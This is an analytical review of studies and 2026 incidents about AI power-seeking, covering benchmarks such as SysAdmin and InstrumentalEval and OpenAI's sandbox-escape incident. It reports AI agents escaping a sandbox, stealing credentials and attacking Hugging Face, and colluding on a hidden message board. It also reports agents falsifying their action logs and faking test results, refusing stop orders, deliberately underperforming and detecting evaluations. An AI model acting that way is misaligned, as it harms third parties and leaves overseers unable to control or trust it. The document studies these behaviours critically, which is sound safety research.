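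Such labels limit how accurate any detector can appear. Guo and colleagues measured how often Jev ranked a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where guessing would be right half the time. They picked Jev's best questions using half of the items and tested them on the other half. Jev ranked the pair correctly 83% of the time for power and 91% for harm, perhaps because harm is easier to recognise from the wording. They attribute a group of 75 errors among the 300 power items to the annotations, the order of the options and faults in the text. Each 300-item set had between 54 and 65 items with unfilled placeholders for names or other details.

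The order of the options strongly affected the models' choices. Across four versions of the benchmark, the models chose option B on 75% to 78% of items. They picked the option with the worse label 71% to 76% of the time when it was B, but only 16% to 26% of the time when it was A. A program that ignored the text and picked B 76% of the time would produce almost the same figures (76% and 24%). Its power-seeking rate would be 55% if the worse option were B in 60% of items, and 45% if it were B in 40% of them. Presenting every item in both orders would remove that difference, but the choices of a model that ignored the text would still be uninformative.

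### One changed label among 31

InstrumentalEval, which He and colleagues released in 2025, uses 76 written tasks instead of games to test for convergent instrumental goals and related behavior. The tasks cover deception, hacking, evading shutdown, self-copying, hiding unwanted behavior, and appearing aligned for strategic reasons. A second language model judges each response. The test covers only what a model writes, whereas other researchers have given models working computer systems and counted what the models did.

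Guo and colleagues used 31 responses, of which the judge had marked nine as showing instrumental convergence. They report that one changed label moves a detector's F1 score by about 0.1. F1 combines the share of real cases that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Jev's F1 on a general question was 0.46, which fits three hits, one false alarm and six misses. The effect of a single label is then easy to calculate:

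| Labels | Hits | False alarms | Misses | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0.46 |
| The false alarm becomes a real case | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0.57 |
| One hit becomes a negative case | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |

Jev's answers are identical in all three rows. The tested model's own rate would also change, from 29% to 32% or 26%.

The judge's labels may be unreliable. In one shutdown scenario, two responses finished the queue of tasks before shutting down, but the judge labeled only one as instrumental convergence. When a different judge scored 30 of the responses, its agreement with the first was 0.29 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If both judges flagged about 29% of responses, they would have agreed on about 71% of the 30 labels, compared with 59% by chance, so about nine labels would depend on the choice of judge.

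Using the full set of tasks helps, but doesn't solve the problem. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, 2026) gave all 76 tasks to 16 successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model. The judge flagged 25% of responses after the model had trained on example answers and 38% after it had trained on preferences between answers. During reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the rate rose to 46% and then fell to 12%. The rate should have kept rising if instrumental behavior simply grew with this kind of training.

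Alparslan and colleagues also checked whether the wording of the tasks could explain the pattern. They sorted the tasks by whether the prompt used harmful language, described a good cause or presented people as obstacles. Together these features explained 15% of the variation in scores, and correcting for harmful language did not change the difference between the first and last versions. They varied the tone of the request but not whether the model was playing a character, so the worry about role-play in MACHIAVELLI remains.

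The peak of 46% is the least reliable part of the result. The main judge flagged 35 of the 76 responses at that point, but a second judge disagreed with it on 34, so their agreement was little better than chance. The result for the final version is more reliable because the judges agreed on 88% of its responses. Between the first version and the final one, 13 tasks went from flagged to unflagged and three went the other way, a difference that chance would produce about one time in 50.

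## Counting power-seeking acts by AI system administrators

Written scenarios and text games don't show what a model would do with a working computer. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) gave seven models a Linux server to administer and counted their attempts to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the assigned tasks required. This definition of power-seeking comes from the paper that introduced MACHIAVELLI.

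### Ten jobs on one server

The server runs in a sandbox, isolated from real systems. A model works through ten jobs in a fixed order, with up to 25 turns for each. Typical jobs include securing remote logins, stopping the program that is using the most processor time, and creating an account that can only read log files. At each turn the model gives a command and its reasoning, and it can end the job. All ten jobs take place in one conversation, so the model can see its earlier failures. It can also see the names of upcoming jobs, and automatic tests report its results as it works.

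The baseline for each job is the minimum access and resources it requires, and only what a model acquires beyond that counts as power-seeking. A model may raise its own privileges if the job calls for it. But if the job is to create a read-only account, a model that also gives itself unrestricted administrator rights has exceeded the baseline. Using the job description as the standard settles in advance whose intentions matter.

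Applying the rule still takes judgement, since nobody can list every command that a repair might need. Azarm and colleagues gave that decision to an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reads the full record of commands and reasoning. Early versions of the judge flagged too much, so the researchers rewrote its instructions. In the final version it ignores unneeded use of administrator rights where that is standard practice. The judge sorts what remains into five categories:

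| Category | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Environment modification | Reinterpreting a job to justify wider changes | 2.38% |
| Resource acquisition | Collecting data or computing power the job doesn't need | 0.87% |
| Self-preservation | Setting up a way to keep running, or resisting shutdown | 0.34% |
| Increasing autonomy | Raising its own privileges unnecessarily | 0.27% |
| Strategic concealment | Hiding what it has done | 0.25% |

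The judge can give part of a point for a mild case, so these averages don't add up to the share of tasks it flagged.

The researchers also varied whether the models' instructions included each of two sentences: a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests, and a warning that someone would review its approach for shortcuts. Models saw neither sentence, only the threat, only the warning, or both, which made four conditions. Seven models did each of ten jobs ten times in each condition, for a total of 7 × 4 × 10 × 10 = 2,800 tasks.

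### From 51 flags to 40

The judge flagged 51 tasks, or 1.82%. Two graduate researchers read all 51 and upheld 40, or 1.43%. The published rates imply the following counts by model, and the last column will matter later:

| Model | Flagged tasks (of 400) | Corrected rate | Score for refusing a stop order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 5.56% | 0.029 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1.54% | 0.340 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 1.03% | 0.713 |
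| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 0.78% | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 0.78% | 0.295 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3 | 0.28% | 0.028 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0.00% | 0 |

Nearly half of the flags belong to one model. The differences among the five models with three to eight flags could easily be chance.

The correction uses two properties of the judge. Its specificity is the share of harmless tasks that it leaves unflagged, and its sensitivity is the share of power-seeking tasks that it flags:

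corrected rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (specificity + sensitivity − 1)

The judge wrongly flagged 11 of 2,760 harmless tasks, so its specificity was 0.996. Azarm and colleagues put its sensitivity at 1. For all the models together, the formula turns 1.82% into 1.43%, which is simply 40 out of 2,800. (The rates by model fit 13 overturned flags rather than the stated 11, but the difference is less than a tenth of a percentage point.)

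When applied to a single model, the formula assumes that the judge mistakenly flagged harmless tasks at the same rate for every model. That is doubtful, because Gemini 2.5 Pro made unusual errors that resembled power-seeking. If all 11 overturned flags were on its tasks, its rate would be 13 in 400, or 3.25%, instead of 5.56%. The reviewers had read every flagged task, so counting the upheld flags for each model would have been more informative than using the formula.

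A sensitivity of 1 is a stronger assumption, since it means that none of the 2,749 unflagged tasks involved power-seeking. The reviewers read 51 of them, picked at random, then an unspecified number more, and found no power-seeking. Finding none in 51 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a power-seeking rate as high as 5.7% among the unflagged tasks. That would be about 157 missed tasks, enough to raise the overall rate from 1.4% to 7%. Nothing suggests that the true figure is so high, but the reviewers would have had to read about 200 unflagged tasks without finding a miss to be confident that the judge had missed fewer cases than it caught.

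Azarm and colleagues also checked that the judge could recognise power-seeking. They told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges, go beyond its assigned tasks and carry on despite signals to stop, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. The judge evidently detects blatant cases, but this is weak evidence that it detects subtler ones, because a model that follows such instructions has no reason to be discreet. The 100% is also not directly comparable with the main experiment's 1.82%, which is a share of tasks rather than runs. If the 51 flagged tasks all came from different runs, 18% of that experiment's 280 runs contained one.

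The threat of termination had no clear effect. The judge flagged 14 tasks with neither sentence, 7 with the threat alone, 15 with the warning of review alone and 15 with both. Chance would produce a split as uneven as 14 to 7 about one time in five. The threat also tested power-seeking only indirectly. The way to avoid termination was to pass more tests, which a model can do by working harder or by cheating, without any extra access.

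### Hard jobs and mistakes

The judge flagged longer attempts more often. It flagged 1.0% of attempts that took five turns or fewer and 8.7% of those that took 16 to 20. Azarm and colleagues treat the number of turns as a sign of difficulty and conclude that some models misbehave more on harder tasks.

Other explanations fit the same figures. As with longer playthroughs in MACHIAVELLI, a longer attempt gives a model more chances to be flagged. If every turn carried the same risk and the short attempts averaged four turns, a rate of 1.0% would grow to about 4.4% at 18 turns, which is half the observed rate. Flagged acts may also lengthen attempts, because a model that takes on unassigned work uses extra turns to do it.

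An experimenter can separate these explanations by creating the obstacle on purpose. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) did this with ten models and seven jobs, such as preventing a budget shortfall from slowing a cloud service. Every job had an official procedure and a shortcut, and a program checked the system's final state to see whether the model had taken the shortcut. When the rules forbade the shortcut and the official procedure worked, models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 attempts. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, models took the shortcut in 37 of 210. Faced with the same budget shortfall, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and reported that the finance department would sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the problem and left the job unfinished.

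Obstacles therefore raise the rate, at least when they make it impossible to succeed honestly. Stronger language, which described the job as critical, left the number of shortcuts unchanged at 4 in 210.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors are harder to classify. The names of later jobs were visible from the start, and the model sometimes finished one job and began the next without waiting for instructions. It guessed what the next job was from its name, then installed tools and wrote programs for it. In one run it invented a data-processing project. The judge recorded these acts as environment modification because the model had gone far beyond its task.

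Azarm and colleagues think that many of these acts were hallucinations (confident inventions) or failures of ability rather than attempts to gain influence. They admit that models like Gemini 2.5 Pro would have lower scores if they had counted hallucinations separately. Carlsmith's definition would exclude simple misunderstandings, but a company might still want to count them, because an administrator that changes a server after imagining an order can do as much damage as one trying to gain influence. The remedies differ, though, since hiding the list of later jobs might prevent the imagined order but would do nothing to stop a deliberate attempt.

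A model can also have a clean record because it is incompetent. Grok 4 Fast had no flags in 400 tasks, but it usually gave up on a difficult job after four or five turns. It completed at most 43% of its jobs in any condition, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2 and 81% for Claude Opus 4.6. It seldom got into the long, frustrating attempts in which other models went wrong. Giving up early may be a good quality in an administrator, but it makes the clean record weak evidence about what a more persistent successor would do. A fairer comparison would look at models on the same jobs over the same number of turns, or keep Grok 4 Fast working for as long as the others.

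### Refusing an order to stop

The choice of definition affects the headline result more than the judge's errors do. Partway through some jobs, Azarm and colleagues sent the model a security alert telling it to abandon its work. The alert carried a verification code that also appeared in the model's original instructions, but several models often refused. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest refusal score, 0.713, although the paper's text gives its rate as 60 to 70%.

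The headline power-seeking figure excludes these refusals. Azarm and colleagues scored them separately as resistance to goal modification, even though their list of signs of power-seeking includes resisting shutdown or oversight. If every run contained one alert, adding the refusals to the flags would raise the total from 51 to about 107, or 3.8% of tasks. Opus's rate would rise from 1.5% to about 8.6%, overtaking Gemini 2.5 Pro's 6.3% as the highest of any model.

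Opus argued that the alert was an attempt at impersonation because it came as a user message instead of a system message, the channel for the operator's instructions. It added that someone could have copied the code from those instructions to forge an order. GPT-5.2 called the request unverified and asked for a signed message, which the set-up could not provide. Grok 4 took the alert for a jailbreak, an attempt to trick a model into ignoring its rules, and refused about twice as often when threatened with termination.

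Azarm and colleagues find Opus's argument strange because they could not send Claude a system message mid-conversation, but the model had no way to know that. An agent that obeys anyone who can repeat a code is easy to sabotage, and a careful human administrator might also question an odd message telling her to drop everything. On this reading, the refusals are better evidence of poor authentication than of a wish to stay in control.

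But an order to stop differs from an order to hand over money, because obeying a forged stop order usually causes some delay, while ignoring a real one during a security incident could do far more harm. An agent that was unsure could pause and ask. Repeating the experiment with an alert that the model could verify would help show whether suspicion of impersonation explains the refusals. It would be a good explanation if the refusals disappeared, but would look more like an excuse if they continued.

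The headline count also includes some behaviour that an employer might welcome. When threatened with termination, Opus often went back to fix jobs it had failed earlier, and openly said it was trying to get above the 70% mark. The judge counted this as self-preservation. In one case it gave half a point when the model thought about fixing old failures but never did so.

Specification gaming, or cheating on the tests, is also scored separately. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini sometimes interfered with the tests or faked the results the tests checked for. This could count as evading oversight, but the judge assigns each act to only one category, so these acts were not included in the power-seeking total.

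### What a 1% rate means over 10,000 tasks

Azarm and colleagues describe the rates they found as small but not negligible. At a rate of 1%, a company that gave a model 10,000 tasks should expect about 100 power-seeking acts, usually between 80 and 120. If a monitor caught 90% of them, about ten would still get through. Grok 4 Fast's count of zero in 400 doesn't rule out a rate of 0.75%, or 75 acts in 10,000 tasks.

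To have a 95% chance of no such act in 10,000 tasks, the company would need a model that acted this way less than about once in 195,000 tasks. Showing that a model met this standard would take about 584,000 test tasks without such an act, over 200 times as many tasks as in the whole SysAdmin experiment.

These calculations assume that acts are independent, which may be false. If a model always seeks power on 1% of job types and never on the rest, a company that needs the same job done on 10,000 servers will see either no acts or 10,000. Every run of SysAdmin used the same ten jobs in the same order, so its results can't show whether the risk is small across all job types or large in a few. The count also treats installing an unneeded program the same as creating a secret administrator account, though the second is more serious. Incidents outside tests are a separate kind of evidence.

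### Measuring how behaviour changes with incentives

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* that a single rate doesn't measure a propensity. They compare propensities to the fragility of a glass, which one measures by applying more and more force and noting when the glass breaks. Counting how often it has broken doesn't measure its fragility, because that depends on how people have handled it. On their account, a capability is how a system's behaviour changes as a task becomes more demanding, and a propensity is how its behaviour changes as the incentives change.

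The proposed method has four steps. First, the researcher states exactly which system is under test, because a model with a content filter may behave differently from the same model without one. Second, the researcher hypothesises which features of the situation influence the behaviour. Third, the researcher places those features on a scale before any testing, without looking at how the system behaves. Finally, the researcher varies the features and estimates the probability of the behaviour at each point, which produces a curve rather than a single number.

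A test of this kind could use the log-tidying agent. Suppose the company's rules always forbid extra logins. A second login becomes more useful to the agent as its connection becomes less reliable, because it could get back in and finish the job. The agent has the same rights and the same job throughout, and only the stated chance of losing the connection changes. With invented results:

| Chance that the connection drops | Model A leaves a login | Model B leaves a login |
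|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 0% |
| 25% | 3% | 0% |
| 50% | 3% | 1% |
| 75% | 3% | 3% |
| 100% | 3% | 11% |

Both models average 3%, so they would score the same on a simple count. Model A leaves extra logins whether or not they help, which suggests a habit or a misunderstanding. Model B leaves more of them as the advantage grows, as instrumental convergence predicts. A control version, in which the extra login would stop working along with the first, should bring Model B's rate back to about zero. Telling 3% from 11% reliably takes about 160 runs at each level, and telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300. SysAdmin had 700 tasks per condition.

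Several groups have built parts of such a test. *PropensityBench* (2025) grades pressures from level 1 to level 9. A deadline, for instance, shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour. The data company Scale AI describes another of the benchmark's pressures as an offer of more authority or unrestricted data access once the task is done, so the reward is a form of power.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues included a control for usefulness. When the rules allowed the shortcut and it helped, models took it in 17 of 210 attempts. When the rules allowed it but it didn't help, they took it once. Usefulness clearly matters, but both versions permitted the shortcut, so the contrast doesn't show that models break rules more often when doing so helps. The headline rate of 5.1% comes from 86 shortcuts in 1,680 attempts, and about 18 of those shortcuts were permitted.

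In the largest experiment of this type, AISI's *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) placed 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces and independently varied 12 features of each workplace, collecting over 600,000 samples. It measured effects as changes in the odds of unsanctioned behaviour, roughly meaning acts that people would disapprove of. Doubling the odds takes a rate from 1% to 2%, or from 33% to 50%, so rare and common behaviour can be compared on one scale.

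Giving a model a goal of its own, or a conflict between its goal and people's, usually made unsanctioned behaviour more common. Whether the behaviour would achieve anything had little effect on how often it occurred. Järviniemi and colleagues read this as some evidence that consequences weren't strongly driving the models, which seems to conflict with the result from *Instrumental Choices*. They add that their changes to the act's effectiveness were subtle and that they don't know whether the models noticed them. Some of the behaviour may also have an innocent explanation. Recent Claude models reacted strongly to goal conflict in a scenario where the user asked for an urgent email, but in many cases they had asked the user for clarification instead of sending it.

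Rare behaviour is also hard to measure. In their first scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues usually saw no unsanctioned acts, so they revised the scenarios until some appeared. Suppose a researcher adjusts a scenario that includes a threat until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. Part of the drop may be regression to the mean, because the researcher selected a version in which the count happened to be high. The AISI team reduced this problem by testing each revision on randomly chosen models and combinations of features. But they still selected scenarios that produced bad behaviour, so the rates may not apply to ordinary work.

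PowerSeeking Bench goes much further in that direction. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) built it for *SafeMCP* to test a defence that removes risky tools from an agent's list before the agent chooses one. Its 112 prompts tell agents to put efficiency above safety, then place obstacles in their way, such as a refused permission. The 80 simulated tools include several that would give an agent more access. Without a defence, GPT-4o mini did something risky in 63% of cases. That figure is useful for comparing defences, but it doesn't measure the same thing as SysAdmin's 1.8%. As with Grok 4 Fast, clean records should be read with caution. One rival defence scored a perfect 1.00 for safety with Llama 3.1 8B, but the agent completed none of the expected work.

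Strengthening an incentive can also change how much skill an act requires and make the scenario look more like a test. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the official procedure, they gave models more reason to take the shortcut, but taking it also required the skill to get round the block, so capability and propensity varied together. In the AISI experiment, adding a goal conflict as much as doubled the odds that Claude 4.5 models would remark on being tested. A curve that flattens at high pressure might therefore reflect evaluation awareness instead of restraint.

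Voudouris and colleagues hope that such curves will let researchers extrapolate from safe conditions to dangerous ones, as engineers estimate a material's strength without loading it until it breaks. Engineers can rely on a tested theory of how materials behave under load, but Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that no comparable theory exists for the incentives of AI systems. Without one, someone who had seen only the first four rows for Model B couldn't say whether the fifth would be 5% or 50%.

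## Keeping frontier models controlled during training and release in 2026

Researchers can safely count power-seeking acts in a sandbox only if the model stays inside it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Over the next four months, OpenAI paused training twice, released one model with restrictions, shelved another, and released a third that had crossed OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement.

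### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit one specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The company uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without the internet, but they found ways to leave messages for one another and to get online, and between 11 and 13 July many of them attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company never intended to release.

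Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Whether that is a high rate depends on which agents one divides by:

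| Agents counted | Number | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched | 20,000 (assumed) | 3.5% |
| Agents that used the message board | About 1,200 | 58% |
| Agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |

OpenAI kept the number of launched agents confidential, and Wijk and colleagues say only that it was at least tens of thousands. The top row suggests that misbehaviour was fairly rare, but the bottom row suggests that an agent nearly always went along with the others once it had spent some time among them. Predicting what the next agent will do requires knowing whether it will find such a board.

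Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right string for any task without breaking into anything. But they believed a scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject a string obtained the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to learn how this scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer, so the agents could have passed by submitting the string, and the break-in couldn't have improved their results.

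In late July, Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August account still lists searching for solutions online as a primary cause. Wijk and colleagues read the board's messages alongside about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, so their account of the attack itself is more credible. In either version, access to Hugging Face was a way to get a passing mark.

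Impossible tasks made the problem worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." *Instrumental Choices* similarly found that models took forbidden shortcuts far more often when the official procedure was blocked.

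### Whether it was power-seeking

The agents clearly sought power by SysAdmin's definition, which counts acts that go beyond what the task requires. The instructions allowed them to exploit one specified weakness, but they took credentials and administrator access to computers that had nothing to do with it. They also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small successful tests of this. The total number of such acts is much harder to settle, because if one agent finds a stolen credential and hundreds use it, that could count as one act or hundreds.

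Carlsmith's definition also requires that the acts arise from a problem with the system's objectives. The agents had such a problem, since they were trying to satisfy an imagined scorer instead of doing the task. There is also some evidence that they came to treat access as worth having in general, much like a convergent instrumental goal. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and went after information, credentials and other things that might be broadly useful to the group.

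Other evidence suggests that the agents weren't attached to power. Several agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, or end their runs, so that others could learn about the scorer. An agent with a strong drive to keep itself running wouldn't do this, although Bostrom had expected software with many copies to care less about any one of them. The incident is a good example of power-seeking if the term includes gathering power as a means, as expected from the convergence argument, but a poor one if it means wanting power for its own sake.

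The evidence about the agents' motives is also weaker than the evidence about what they did. It comes from what the agents wrote while reasoning, which was far too much for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, instances of which had taken part in the attack. They found that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them.

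An outcome-based definition depends on whether the agents ended up able to bring about more, and they did. They could run programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and by 19 July they also had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. This is close to what Tarsney calls inclusion, because an agent that gains rights and loses none can still do everything it could do before. But Hugging Face cut off the agents' access to its servers on 13 July. None of the access brought the agents closer to a passing mark, so test scores alone would not have shown the gain.

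### The August pause

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents knocked out a piece of shared infrastructure. Security staff repaired the fault they knew about and evaluations resumed, but the people leading the response didn't know the message board existed.

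On 9 July, when the agents were already talking to one another again, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and below High in AI self-improvement. High and Critical are capability thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards a model needs based on its abilities. The ratings may have been accurate, but they covered only the abilities of models that OpenAI was about to release, and the trouble came mostly from the behaviour of a model that it wasn't going to release.

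OpenAI could have measured that behaviour. It already used monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before acting, but it didn't run them on these evaluations. When it later ran them on old records, it found that agents had probed their surroundings for hidden files and weak limits more and more often during a training run that contributed to the internal model. The agents had also sent each other more unauthorised messages. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident using what it had learned about these behaviours.

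To find out what a model can do at its best, testers switch off the protections that customers' versions have, so the most informative capability tests take place when the model is most likely to misbehave. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could drop more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT.

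OpenAI had a second reason to slow down on 7 August, when its tests of Astra, the model it planned to release next, and experts' views led it to conclude that it couldn't rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run while it tried smaller ones and checked its safeguards. Some work was slowly resuming by 26 August, and OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

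The decision to stop therefore rested on one serious incident and one capability result that OpenAI couldn't interpret confidently. The decision to restart is harder to assess because OpenAI's capability thresholds don't specify how well a model has to behave before training can continue. OpenAI did strengthen its monitoring. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

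### GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating

At the start of September, OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model under the Preparedness Framework. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI set out these conditions before the release and used both automated and expert-led tests. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which the model found unknown flaws in a web browser and used them to escape a sandbox.

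OpenAI still released the model, 27 days after the August warning. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation and encrypted copies of the model among the precautions. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got it first, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers could use its strongest cyber abilities. The standard version refuses advanced cybersecurity work but still has the ability to do it, so the control depends on how reliably the model refuses and how well the testers are chosen.

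Nothing in a Critical rating shows how the model will behave, so OpenAI built another test out of the Hugging Face incident. It gives a model a hard or impossible task and checks whether the model stays within its limits. AISI, the UK institute that built RepliBench, also tested a pre-release Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The two tests rank the models in opposite orders:

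| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: goes out of bounds on a hard or impossible task | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: completes an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Ability could account for all of the difference AISI found between Astra and Sol. A run counts only if the model attempts an attack and succeeds, and Astra is much better at attacks. If both models attempted an attack in 42% of runs, and Sol succeeded in 15% of its attempts and Astra in 70%, the results would be 6.3% for Sol and 29.4% for Astra. AISI's figures therefore don't show that Astra is more inclined than Sol to exceed its task, although they do show that it causes damage more often, which matters more to the target's owner.

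OpenAI's result of zero has a different weakness. After July, the company expanded its training to reward models for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely, which is nearly the same behaviour its new test measures. A model could learn to stop in situations that resemble the Hugging Face incident and still go out of bounds in others. The number of runs also matters, since zero cases in 100 runs would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. OpenAI cites other evidence that Astra is safer than Sol, including better responses to people who ask for help with fraud or violent attacks, but a model that refuses such requests could still exceed its instructions on a legitimate task.

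OpenAI's launch figures weren't final either. On 22 September, nearly three weeks after release, OpenAI (2026) added a note to Astra's system card to explain that it had updated some alignment evaluations. The results from the new versions are in an appendix.

### Evaluation awareness and covert underperformance

How far evaluation awareness distorts a measured rate of misbehaviour depends on how many of its tests a model recognises. Suppose, as a worst case, that a model never goes out of bounds when it recognises a test. Then:

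measured rate = (1 − share of tests recognised) × rate when unrecognised

Suppose a model stays in bounds whenever it recognises a test, and goes out of bounds in 20% of the cases it doesn't recognise as tests. If it recognises half of its tests, the measured rate will be 10%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 90% of its tests, the measured rate will fall to 2%, and the developer may report an improvement in safety.

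In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blogger's review of OpenAI's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. He adds that the older model was already highly aware of being evaluated, sometimes without mentioning it in its reasoning. Unstated awareness is harder to measure. Developers can count the runs in which a model writes that it suspects a test, but it may also have suspected one in many of the remaining runs.

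Awareness can distort capability scores too. OpenAI has reported covert underperformance on safety research, where a model does worse than it could without admitting it. A refusal is visible in the results, but covert underperformance looks like inability, so a developer who relies on the score may require weaker safeguards than the model needs. Mowshowitz raises this possibility for biology, where GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some tests. The drop could also be chance or a real loss of skill, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

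Deliberate underperformance by models matters especially in safety research because developers increasingly use models to check other models. OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training, and the outside investigators of the July attack needed GPT-5.6 Sol to read the evidence. If a model does such work badly on purpose, the errors end up in the measurements that are supposed to reveal them.

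### The second pause and a shelved model

On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents probing US government websites during the summer, though the September incident and the earlier ones could both have contributed.

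This time the evidence came from inside a training run, and no release test could have supplied it. Developers run release tests when a model is nearly finished, but its abilities and habits develop over weeks of training. During those weeks the developer also gives it tools. Reinforcement learning for agents lets a model run programs, install software and attempt real work, then rewards whatever succeeds. In July the agents began with a service that existed only to let them install ordinary software. If a forbidden trick earns a reward before anyone notices, training makes the trick more likely, and OpenAI believes this may have happened with the internal model.

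Training can also produce side effects that nobody rewards directly. OpenAI trains some agents to share work with others, and it thinks this training led to the unauthorised messages. It could stop the training, but customers want agents that can work together.

A few days later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In its other major decision that September, OpenAI had responded to a Critical capability rating by releasing the model with restrictions, whereas this finding about propensity led it not to release the model at all.

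That may be the right order, since a developer can use refusals to block access to a dangerous ability more easily than it can contain a model that ignores restrictions. But the finding doesn't show whether GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra or the tests had improved, because OpenAI had revised its alignment evaluations that same month.

OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. By 21 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, along with results from tests in which the model used tools to do long tasks, so it had restarted tool-using evaluations of its most capable models by then. The release doesn't show exactly when they restarted. It also doesn't prove that large training runs had restarted, because OpenAI could have trained much of GPT-6.2 Astra before the pause.

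### GPT-6.2 Astra and the self-improvement threshold

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. Its cheaper sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol, does not:

| Model | Released | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | Critical | Below High |
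| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Critical | High |

A restricted release makes sense for cybersecurity, where much of the danger comes from what customers might do with the model, but less sense for self-improvement, because the developer is best placed to use a model to build its successor. OpenAI was using GPT-6.2 Astra internally before releasing it. By the time a company announces a threshold at release, the period when the ability mattered most may have passed. OpenAI's claim also covers only released models, so an internal model could cross the threshold and never be released.

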